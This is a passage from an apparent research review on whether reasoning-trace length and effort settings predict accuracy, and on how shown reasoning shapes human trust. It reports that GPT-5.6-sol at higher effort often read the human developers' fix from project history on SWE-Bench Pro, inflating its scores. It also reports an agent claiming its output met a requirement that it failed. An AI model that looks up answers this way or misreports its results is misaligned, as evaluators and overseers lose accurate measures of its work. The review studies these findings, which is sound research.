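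Part of the gain may come simply from shortening the traces. All of them had ended in wrong answers, so cutting one back to an earlier point should remove some of whatever led to the error and help somewhat, even if the failed branch did no special harm. None of the settings removed an equally long stretch of ordinary steps, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from cutting alone. The experiment also left out correct traces, in which an abandoned attempt may have given the model useful information.

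### Differences between models and tasks

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, compared four models on 150 competition problems from a benchmark called MATH-500. Each model answered every problem three times. The researchers sorted each model's 450 traces by length and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles, of 45. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth |
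|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4 | 91.1 | 51.1 | 24.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3 | 100.0 | 68.9 | 84.4 |

R1's accuracy rose a little from the shortest traces to the third and fourth tenths, then fell to less than half of its peak. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100 percent in the second tenth to 68.9 percent in the ninth, then rose to 84.4 percent in the last, a gain of seven correct answers out of 45. Zhai and colleagues describe Qwen3's accuracy as essentially flat, but it is fairer to say that its longest traces were not its least accurate.

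The researchers' explanation is that an unusually long trace from R1 or its distilled version indicates that the model is failing to solve the problem, whereas a long trace is normal for Qwen3 and QwQ because they write long traces for almost every problem.

A second possible explanation is the token limit, which Zhai and colleagues give as 8,192 tokens. The longest tenth of Qwen3's traces averaged 8,898 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, and QwQ's longest also exceeded the limit, so it can't have applied to those two models as described. The longest traces from R1 and the distilled model averaged about 4,500 and 4,700 words, which is at least 6,000 tokens and probably more, because formulas take many tokens per word. If the limit did apply to these two models, some of their longest traces may have been cut off and marked wrong, which would exaggerate both their collapse and their difference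 from Qwen3.

These deciles also mix easy problems with hard ones. Zhai and colleagues partly correct for this in R1's traces. When they kept only traces at or below the median length for their problem's difficulty level, accuracy was 87.6 percent, against 79.8 percent for all traces. Accuracy in the longer half must therefore have been about 72 percent. The 16-point gap between the halves is still substantial, although difficulty also varies within each level.

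The relation between length and accuracy varies across other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports several individual AIME problems on which R1's accuracy first rose with trace length and then fell. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers tests of theory of mind, which ask what a character in a story believes, or what one character thinks another believes. Errors clustered among extremely long responses. The clustering was strongest on the most complex of the three tests and weakest on the simplest, much as Feng and colleagues found for mathematics. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* found no clear relation between length and accuracy on image questions that depend mainly on seeing correctly. A model that has misread a picture can reason about it for a long time without discovering the mistake.

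Longer traces can also score better than shorter ones. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested whether models could work out which factors cause which others in a real text. It scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding true causal links and penalizes proposing false ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter, and most of the other models also improved modestly. The correlation between length and score was statistically significant for only two models, Kimi K2 and R1. Both correlations were below 0.2, which means that length accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in either model's scores.

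The type of answer may explain the difference, though no study here tested this directly. A competition problem has one answer, and a model still writing after 10,000 tokens has often failed to find it. A causal diagram has many parts, so a model that keeps going may find more of them. If so, a long trace would be a bad sign on a math problem but a mildly good one on a literature search, and users who learned what length means on one kind of task could misjudge answers on the other.

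### Length as a confidence estimate

If wrong answers tend to have longer traces, a short trace can serve as a sign of confidence. Researchers who use length this way reverse the AUC introduced earlier, so that it is the probability that a random wrong answer has a longer trace than a random correct one. Values above 0.5 then mean that longer traces go with errors.

Devic and colleagues tested how well trace length predicts wrong answers, using six reasoning models and ten sets of questions, including medical exams and trivia. They compared length with the confidence each model stated when asked how sure it was. On average, the AUC for length came within two or three hundredths of the AUC for stated confidence. For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUC for length averaged 0.728, with a low of 0.616 on a set of graduate-level questions and a high of 0.810 on trivia. The two signals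 also carried different information. Putting them on the same scale and adding them beat either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons for the larger models.

With an AUC around 0.7, an overseer who sorts answers by trace length will still misjudge many of them. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and 60 percent of its wrong answers and 25 percent of its right ones have long traces. An overseer who sets aside the answers with long traces will remove 120 wrong answers and 200 right ones, so 62.5 percent of the answers removed are correct. Of the 680 answers with short traces, 80 are wrong. Length is somewhat informative, since 88 percent of the short-trace answers are correct compared with 80 percent of all answers, but it is a poor reason to accept or reject any one answer.

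Devic and colleagues also checked whether length predicted errors only because harder questions lead to longer traces. In 10,000 mathematics questions that another AI model had sorted by difficulty, length still predicted errors better than chance within each difficulty level. Both length and stated confidence predicted errors less well on hard questions where the model was usually wrong, so length would help an overseer least where errors are most common.

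They proposed that the signal comes from training models to reason, because it was weak or absent in the models the reasoning models were built from. Althoubi's results contradict this. He gave 1,171 problems to six open models, running two of them with reasoning both on and off, and collected eight answers to each problem. On MATH-500, length had an average AUC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest AUC. Althoubi had predicted the opposite in writing before the analysis.

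He attributes the difference to the answer format. When models had to write their own answers to mathematics problems, the AUC for length was between 0.757 and 0.965. When they picked from a list of options, it was between 0.521 and 0.798. The multiple-choice range is close to what Devic and colleagues had found on tests that were largely multiple choice. Lengths vary more in open-ended mathematics, so they are more useful there for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

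Lucky guesses also limit how well any confidence signal can perform on multiple choice. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6 percent of GPQA-Diamond right, when blind guessing would get 25 percent. Althoubi assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, and calculates that 53 percent of its correct answers were luck. A perfect signal would rank the other 47 percent above every wrong answer, but it would score lucky and unlucky guesses the same, and AUC counts a tie as half. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735, and this limit explains part of the apparent weakness of length on multiple choice.

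Length also predicts errors less well on some tasks than on others. In all eight conditions, its AUC was lower on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220, and in most conditions it fell at least as much as that of any other signal Althoubi tested. Two of those four benchmarks were multiple choice, so the format probably explains some of the drop. A rule such as "be careful above 5,000 tokens" might work for one model and one kind of question but fail elsewhere. *SELFDOUBT* also reports that trace length is inconsistent across models.

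Researchers disagree about why length predicts errors. Devic and colleagues point to words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model could easily have continued in several ways. Longer traces contain more of these words, and counting them predicts errors about as well as counting all the tokens. They take this as a sign that length predicts errors because it tracks these points of uncertainty. Althoubi interprets the relationship the other way. In his data, a count of hedging words had an AUC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but once he removed the part that length could predict, the AUC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that the words are useful mainly because long traces have more of them.

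Devic and colleagues tested one simpler explanation for why wrong answers have longer traces. A popular training method, GRPO, divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length, so the model gets a smaller penalty for a wrong answer if it is long. They trained one model with GRPO and another with a version that leaves out the division. Wrong answers had longer traces in both models, so the division can't be the only cause.

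Several newer measures are meant to improve on length. *SELFDOUBT* compares how often a trace expresses doubt with how often the model then checks its work. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, note that many existing measures of uncertainty implicitly rely on length. They look for patterns inside the model that are associated with uncertainty, and their score predicts errors even after they control for length. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, any of which can yield a provisional guess at the next token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens for which that guess keeps changing until the deeper layers. This share correlated strongly with accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks. All these measures are much harder for an overseer to use than length, because they require the full trace or access to the model's internals.

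### Length and the complexity of the problem

People may also take a long trace to mean that the problem was complex. To test this link, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. For each of 500,000 mazes, the training data included a trace listing every operation that A\*, a standard search algorithm, performed on the way to the solution. They could measure each maze's complexity exactly by counting the operations A\* needed to solve it.

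The model solved 80 percent of new mazes from the generator used in training, and its traces were roughly as long as those of A\*. On mazes from a generator with a different style, its trace length was no longer related to the work required. The researchers also tried 100 grids with no walls. The model solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. They conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

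A small model that learned by copying an algorithm may not behave like a commercial chatbot. In the larger model that Devic and colleagues tested, correct traces did grow steadily longer as the mathematics questions became harder. The two results are compatible if those questions resembled the model's training data, as competition mathematics often does. Even on familiar material, a trace can be far longer than the question requires. Zhai and colleagues describe a question about where the function log *x*² is defined, on which R1 wrote 86 steps. When they stopped it after the first step and made it answer, its answer was correct. In the remaining steps, R1 repeated the same reasoning and considered, among other things, which kind of logarithm the question meant.

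### What hidden traces conceal

Almost all of these records come from models whose traces researchers could read, and many of these models are small or date from 2025. *To Think or Not To Think* excludes OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from its length analysis because OpenAI does not disclose their reasoning. Results from open models may not hold for closed ones, given how much R1 and Qwen3 differ.

Developers can sometimes learn the length of a reasoning trace even when its text is hidden. Anthropic bills for the whole trace, so a developer with a set of marked questions could use the token counts to test whether longer reasoning goes with errors. The counts would not show why any link exists. Calculating the failed-step fraction requires the text of the trace, and a summary might leave out the dead ends that matter. *SELFDOUBT* points out that commercial services also withhold the probabilities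 the model assigned to its reasoning tokens, which rules out many of the alternatives to length.

An ordinary user has even less information, because a timer measures seconds, not tokens. None of these studies compared response time with correctness. A long wait is probably a weaker sign of error than a long trace, because the wait also depends on the provider's speed and how busy the server is.

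## Experiments that make a model reason more or less

The link between long traces and wrong answers doesn't show whether the extra reasoning helped or hurt. To find out, researchers have to make one model reason more or less on the same task and compare its answers. In most of these experiments, more reasoning raises accuracy at first, and then the gains shrink, stop or sometimes reverse.

### Ways to change the amount of reasoning

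The most convenient tool is the effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers build it in different ways. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Alibaba cuts off Qwen3's reasoning when it reaches a token budget. Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 during training when it exceeded a budget. "High" on one model therefore isn't the same as "high" on another, and nothing in this training guarantees that a higher setting does better on any given task. Many users never choose a level. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on hardware for language models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 reason at max by default.

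With an open model, researchers can also control the trace directly. They can end it at a fixed number of tokens, or force it to continue by replacing the model's end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait". *s1* (2025), an early paper on controlling trace length, reports that the gains from the methods it tested eventually flattened out or ran into practical limits.

Experimenters can also divide the tokens among several separate traces, then take a majority vote or keep the answer with the shortest trace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating all these methods as one "budget", because they fail in different ways. Ten traces of 2,000 tokens contain as much text as one trace of 20,000, but only the long trace tests whether longer reasoning improves an answer.

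### Eight models at different effort settings

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from mid-2026 at up to five effort settings each, keeping the tasks and instructions the same. Two of the four benchmarks need a single reply. These are 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with ten attempts at each, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, with four attempts at each. In the other two, the model works as an agent, so it takes many actions in turn and can reason before each one. These are the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs selected from SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent had one attempt per task at each setting.

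The table gives the percentage of correct answers or solved tasks for five of the models. The top setting was extra-high for the two OpenAI models and max for the rest.

| Model | AIME, low | AIME, high | AIME, top | Terminal-Bench, low | Terminal-Bench, high | Terminal-Bench, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
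| Kimi K3 | 65.7 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Inkling | 77.7 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

All five models scored higher on both benchmarks at the high reasoning setting than at low. Moving from high to the top setting helped less, and three of the ten scores fell. The largest gains came from letting a model reason at all. GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, scored 7.3 percent on AIME with reasoning off and 89.7 percent at low. But Inkling solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off (42.7 percent) than at any other setting.

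A model can also fail tasks at a higher setting that it solved at a lower one, and its total score doesn't show this. When GPT-5.6-sol went from the high to the extra-high setting on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models lost some Terminal-Bench tasks between their lowest and highest settings.

Chance alone would produce many of these reversals. Suppose the model has an even chance of solving 20 of the 89 tasks at either setting. On average, it will solve five of them only at the lower setting and five only at the higher, though neither setting is better. A split of eight to five is therefore unremarkable. Sun and colleagues also looked at DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four published runs at each setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost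 12 tasks and gained seven when effort rose from high to extra-high. But the researchers report that such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they don't claim that higher effort made a model worse at any particular task.

Limits on time and money may also account for some of the losses. Terminal-Bench stops an agent after a set time, and SWE-Bench Pro counts a successful repair as a failure if it costs more than $5. The researchers kept these limits the same at every setting, so an agent that reasons more is more likely to hit them.

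This matters little to someone who runs a task once. As Sun and colleagues point out, higher effort helps "in expectation", but a user gets a single run, which may fail on a task that the model would have solved with less effort.

### Extra work that did not solve anything

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of unneeded effort by looking only at tasks that a model had solved at every effort setting. On these, the average cost at the highest setting was as much as 42 times that at the lowest. GPT-5.6-sol's cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 per task at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, partly because it took almost twice as many steps. The effort setting seems to act more like a multiplier on the work the model would do anyway than like a cap, since an easy task would leave most of a cap unused. An overseer can't tell whether an agent succeeded on such a task from seeing it work several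 times as long.

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the answer more often at higher effort. The benchmark's tasks come from real software projects, and the original test environment included each project's history, where an agent could find the human developers' repair. The model read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high effort.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. In the original environment, GPT-5.6-sol had solved 61.4 percent of tasks at low effort and 77.3 percent at extra-high. After the change, it solved 59.1 percent at both, so the apparent benefit of effort disappeared for this model. Kimi K3 still improved with effort, from 54.5 to 70.5 percent, as did DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 54.5 to 72.7 percent. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks.

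### Effort as a credence good

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't tell how much of it they needed, even after they have used it. A driver whose car runs well after a repair doesn't know whether it needed all the new parts. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is like this. When a model answers correctly at the max effort setting, the user can't tell whether a lower setting would have been enough, and few people would pay to run the same task again at low to find out.

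This gives people little chance to correct a mistaken belief about effort. Someone who always uses the highest setting and usually gets good answers may credit the setting, even though a lower one would often have given the same answers. Even users who can check whether an answer is right lack the feedback represented by the arrow in the lens model.

For tasks with a reliable check, Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure. They used their existing runs to calculate how this would have compared with always using extra-high effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate would have risen from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and its cost would have fallen by 17.4 percent, but four of the eight models would have cost more.

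The higher success rate is less impressive than it looks because escalation gives the model a second attempt. In these reconstructed results, escalation counts every task solved at either low or the top setting, so it could not do worse than the top setting alone. The DeepSWE runs allow a fairer comparison, with two attempts in every case. GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6 percent of tasks with two attempts at low (average cost $1.69), 76.8 percent with low and then extra-high ($3.80), and 79.9 percent with two at extra-high ($6.04). Escalation gave most of the benefit of high effort at a lower cost, but two high-effort attempts still solved more tasks.

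Escalation also depends on a check that catches wrong answers. Programmers may have tests to run, but many users have nothing comparable. Letting the models choose their own effort from the task description did not solve this problem, because their choices were not consistently better than assigning effort at random.

### Tasks on which effort helps

More reasoning effort can help a model that is bad at working through a problem, but it may do little for one that misread the problem or already knows the answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Raising effort from low to the highest setting improved GPT-5.5's score only from 95.0 to 95.6 percent, but improved the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0 to 84.3. Grok 4.3's score fell from 93.1 to 92.9.

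Results on images vary more. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tested models on pictures of mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. Claude models solved between two and six at every setting. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 visual puzzles on which people do far better than models. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4 to 10.6 percent as its cost per puzzle rose almost a hundredfold, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The paper attributes these results to the models' failure to get the right evidence out of the image, which more reasoning doesn't fix.

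*CaveBench* (2026) tests how well models infer the physics of an apparatus from pictures. When reasoning effort rose from low to high, one of the two models, Sol, improved from 59.5 to 74.0 percent, while the other, a Gemini model, fell from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. Even Sol did worse on some types of apparatus, though each type had only ten cases.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave six models much larger budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task. These budgets covered everything the models read and wrote, including repeated attempts. Compared with the budgets evaluators typically use, they raised scores by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. They raised scores by only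 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

These gains measure what a model can reach, which may be more than a user would receive. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, so a score could not fall as the budget grew. In runs without feedback, scores on most benchmarks were lower when they counted only the first or last submission. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a correct answer and then moved away from it.

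### Overthinking and stopping too early

Overthinking takes several forms, and abandoning a correct answer is the most damaging. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for it by dividing each trace into steps and making the model answer after every step. If the model had the right answer at some point and still had it at the end, they called the remaining reasoning verbose. If the final answer was wrong, they called it harmful:

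$$\text{harmful overthinking rate}=\frac{\text{traces that reach the right answer but end on a wrong one}}{\text{all traces}}$$

Most of their models reason about images. One of these, MM-Eureka, scored 75.8 percent on a multiple-choice benchmark when it answered at once and 76.4 percent after its usual reasoning. If it had stopped the first time it reached the right answer, it would have scored 86.0 percent. The 9.6-point difference between the last two scores is its harmful overthinking rate.

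Nobody could use that stopping point in practice, since finding it requires the answer key. The rate also includes lucky guesses, because MM-Eureka's traces on this benchmark averaged about 20 steps, which gave it about 20 chances to land on the right option. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guesswork should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet the harmful rate was higher on free-form questions (24 percent, against 11 percent for multiple choice). That is a fair point, although the free-form questions may also have been harder. Cutting traces short avoided many redundant steps but did not reduce harmful overthinking, because a model that stops early can also miss the step where it would have corrected itself.

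*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) used a similar method on six open models. On average across its benchmarks, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak, depending on the model. Most later steps changed nothing, but those that had an effect were more likely to do harm than early steps were. The true losses are probably somewhat smaller, because a peak picked from many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

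Redundant checking is a milder form. Sun and colleagues labelled what agents did at low and high effort, and found that the agents checked more at high effort, both on tasks they passed at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. Sometimes the agent checked the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's own test of that requirement. The low-effort run passed. Someone reading the trace could easily take all that checking as a reason for confidence.

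The opposite fault is underthinking, or stopping the reasoning too early. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, tested two small models on school and competition mathematics. They concluded that the models wrote too much on easy questions and sometimes too little on hard ones, either because they did not detect the difficulty or because they lacked the knowledge to go further. More reasoning would help only if the model had the knowledge. A short wrong trace looks the same in both cases, but an experiment that raises the reasoning effort can distinguish them. GPT-5.6-terra scored much higher on AIME with reasoning on, which shows that it had the knowledge but needed to reason at greater length to use it.

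### Experiments from 2025 in which more reasoning hurt

In 2025 several groups challenged the idea that longer reasoning is always better. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three small open models keep reasoning by repeatedly inserting "Wait". In one case accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average reasoning trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000 tokens.

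They explain this rise and fall with a simple model in which an answer is a point on a line. The model's answers scatter around one point, and the reward for an answer peaks at another. If *d* is the distance between the two points and *s*² is the sum of the two variances (the spread of the answers and the width of the reward's peak), then

$$\text{average reward}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

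This is largest when *s* = *d*. If the model's typical answer is far off, more scatter helps until *s* reaches *d*, because some answers land near the right one by accident. Beyond that, more scatter spreads the answers too thin. If the typical answer is already right, any scatter hurts. Ghosal and colleagues did find that the answers became more varied as they inserted more "Waits".

The explanation may not carry over to ordinary effort settings. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) found that larger reasoning budgets made most models' errors slightly more consistent. A model forced to keep reasoning is also in an unusual situation, because it may already have said everything useful.

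In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern they call inverse scaling. One task is to count the fruits in a question that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. Its reasoning traces focused on the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on this task, and when the distractions were pieces of computer code, its accuracy improved with higher reasoning effort.

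Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned more, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for different amounts of reasoning, and they also had each model answer the same question five times without a set length, then sorted the answers by length. On logic puzzles, longer traces went with lower accuracy much more consistently when the length was left to the model. With five distractions in the fruit question, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 percent on its shortest traces to 30 percent on its longest, a drop that did not appear when the researchers requested more reasoning. An objection in *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, a page on the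 forum LessWrong, explains the difference. Sorting answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for whether the model got stuck on that attempt. Getting stuck could make the trace long and the answer wrong, without the length causing the error.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, and they report that accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Apparently no one has published a rerun of their tests on the leading models of late 2026, so it isn't known whether those models still get distracted in this way. Two papers test related problems. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted answers by trace length on four other benchmarks. When the prompt contained distracting documents, longer traces went with worse results on all four. Without those documents, longer traces went with better results on two benchmarks and worse results on two. *The Curse of Helpfulness*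 (2026) tested models with reasoning on and off, using texts that contained stray instructions the models were supposed to ignore. Reasoning made small and medium-sized Qwen3 models worse at ignoring the instructions and helped only larger ones. If that pattern is general, today's largest models may be less prone to distraction than those of 2025.

### Keeping the shortest trace

If a model tends to make more mistakes when it reasons at length, a user could ask the same question several times and keep the answer with the shortest trace. *Don't Overthink It*, a 2025 paper by Hassid and colleagues, argues for preferring shorter traces, and Hägele and colleagues list it among the studies that found extended reasoning harmful. Su and colleagues took ten answers to each question and found that the shortest was correct for more than 60 percent of questions. But the shortest answer had the highest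 accuracy in only one of their four combinations of model and benchmark. The second-shortest did best in two and the fourth-shortest in one.

Ghosal and colleagues compared two ways of using a limit of 16,000 tokens: having a model write several traces and taking the most common answer, or extending one trace. Taking the most common answer gave up to 22 percent higher accuracy. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes Shortest Majority Voting, which also takes the length of the traces into account when weighting each answer. Overseers can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, even if the company hides the reasoning.

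### A better average and a longer trace

Raising a model's reasoning effort may improve its average accuracy, but a longer trace on a particular question does not necessarily mean a better answer. Hägele and colleagues tested both effects on the same science questions, using Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models from 2025. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy. When the researchers held the budget fixed and compared each model's longer and shorter traces on the same question, accuracy was about the same.

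Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, the error its answers share across attempts, and variance, the error that comes from its answers changing between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error in longer reasoning traces. A second attempt is therefore more likely to give a different answer when the model has reasoned unusually long on a question.

An invented example shows how effort can help even when long traces are a bad sign. A model answers one question 200 times at each of two settings, and we divide the answers at each setting by the length of their traces:

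| Setting | Shorter half | Longer half | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 66 of 100 correct (about 1,000 tokens) | 54 of 100 correct (about 3,000 tokens) | 60% |
| High effort | 82 of 100 correct (about 6,000 tokens) | 68 of 100 correct (about 14,000 tokens) | 75% |

High effort is the better choice for anyone who can choose the setting. At that setting, a trace of 14,000 tokens should make them less confident in the answer than one of 6,000. A user who doesn't know the setting can't tell from length alone how much of a 14,000-token trace is due to high effort, which is a good sign, and how much is due to the model having trouble, which is a bad one.

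## Experiments that vary how much reasoning people read

Few experiments have kept an AI's answer the same while changing how much text comes with it, and the two main ones had conflicting results. In one, readers became more confident as explanations got longer. In the other, people followed an AI more often when they saw some of its reasoning, but showing them about three times as much made almost no further difference.

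### Nine ways to explain the same answer

Steyvers and colleagues used three models that answer without first writing a trace: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Google's PaLM2. All three are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. After a model had given its answer, the researchers had it write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For a long explanation, the prompt set no limit. For a short one, it asked for as few words as possible. The shortest style was a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The median word counts were:

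| Model and questions | Long | Short | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The 179 participants, about 60 for each model, each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. Nobody saw the same question twice, but different people saw the same question with different styles of explanation. Because long and short explanations accompanied the same questions and answers, length did not indicate whether an answer was right.

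Readers used it anyway. They were more confident after long explanations than after short ones (a Bayes factor of 25) and more confident after short ones than after the bare statement (a Bayes factor of over 100). A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$\text{Bayes factor}=\frac{\text{probability of the data if length affects confidence}}{\text{probability of the data if it does not}}$$

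A person can update their odds that an effect exists by multiplying them by the Bayes factor. If they thought length was as likely as not to have an effect, a Bayes factor of 25 would raise the odds to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. The factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a slight rise in confidence can produce a large Bayes factor if people show it consistently enough.

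A hundred extra words made people surer of the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement, where 0.5 is chance. The Bayes factor for a difference between them was 0.23, meaning the data were about four times as probable if there was no difference. Length therefore misled people in the no-information sense (positive *u*, zero *v*).

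Both AUCs were so low partly because the researchers varied the stated certainty without regard to how likely the model was to be right. Readers relied heavily on that certainty, so this added noise to everyone's ratings, though wording that matches the model's own confidence can help readers. In a separate experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations, and the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The AUC for the models' internal probabilities was much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

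These readers also had little knowledge to check an explanation against. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants rated the AI's answer and then chose their own, which matched the AI's 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of those questions. Participants who rated their own expertise above 50 percent were not reliably better at judging the AI.

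However, the long and short explanations did not always make the same case. One question asked what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after the first hits the second and sticks to it. The correct answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's long "not sure" explanation begins with doubts but then argues that velocity is probably right, while the short "not sure" version ends by naming a different option, momentum. Anyone who trusted the long version more in this case was responding to its content. Wood and colleagues handled this better in their experiment on environmental preservation, where the long and short arguments made the same points.

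### A hiring task with private knowledge

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reasons before it answers. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. They saw each candidate's ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and could learn from ten past hiring decisions. The AI had the same information. Participants first decided alone whether to hire the candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents.

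For the second 20 candidates, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. A formula set the chance that hiring was the correct decision, with a weight of 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for personality fit. The AI therefore lacked the most important of the three ratings, and a sensible participant would overrule it more often than before. Participants did not learn during the task which decisions had been right.

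Each participant belonged to one of three groups of about 250 people. One group saw no reasoning, only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another saw a brief text that gave one reason for the recommendation. The third saw an extensive text that gave three. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the brief text is about 60 words long and the extensive one about 180. The results were:

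| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without private knowledge | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with private knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from private knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once people had private knowledge, seeing one reason raised their agreement with the AI by 4 points. Seeing two more raised it by another 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Before they had that knowledge, the first reason raised agreement by 1.3 points, just short of significance, and the other two raised it by another 0.7.

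Everyone made better decisions with the personality rating, but people who had seen reasoning gained less from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and neglect what only they knew. The drop in agreement fits this account, since it was 11.5 points without reasoning but only 8.7 with the brief text and 9.0 with the extensive one.

The smaller gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because each gain is the difference between two phases. A gain can be smaller because people did worse in the second phase or because they did better in the first. Chen and colleagues say that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people knew only what the AI knew, since following the AI was then usually wise. So although the gain was 3.2 points smaller with the extensive text than with no reasoning, the text may not have caused that many extra mistakes.

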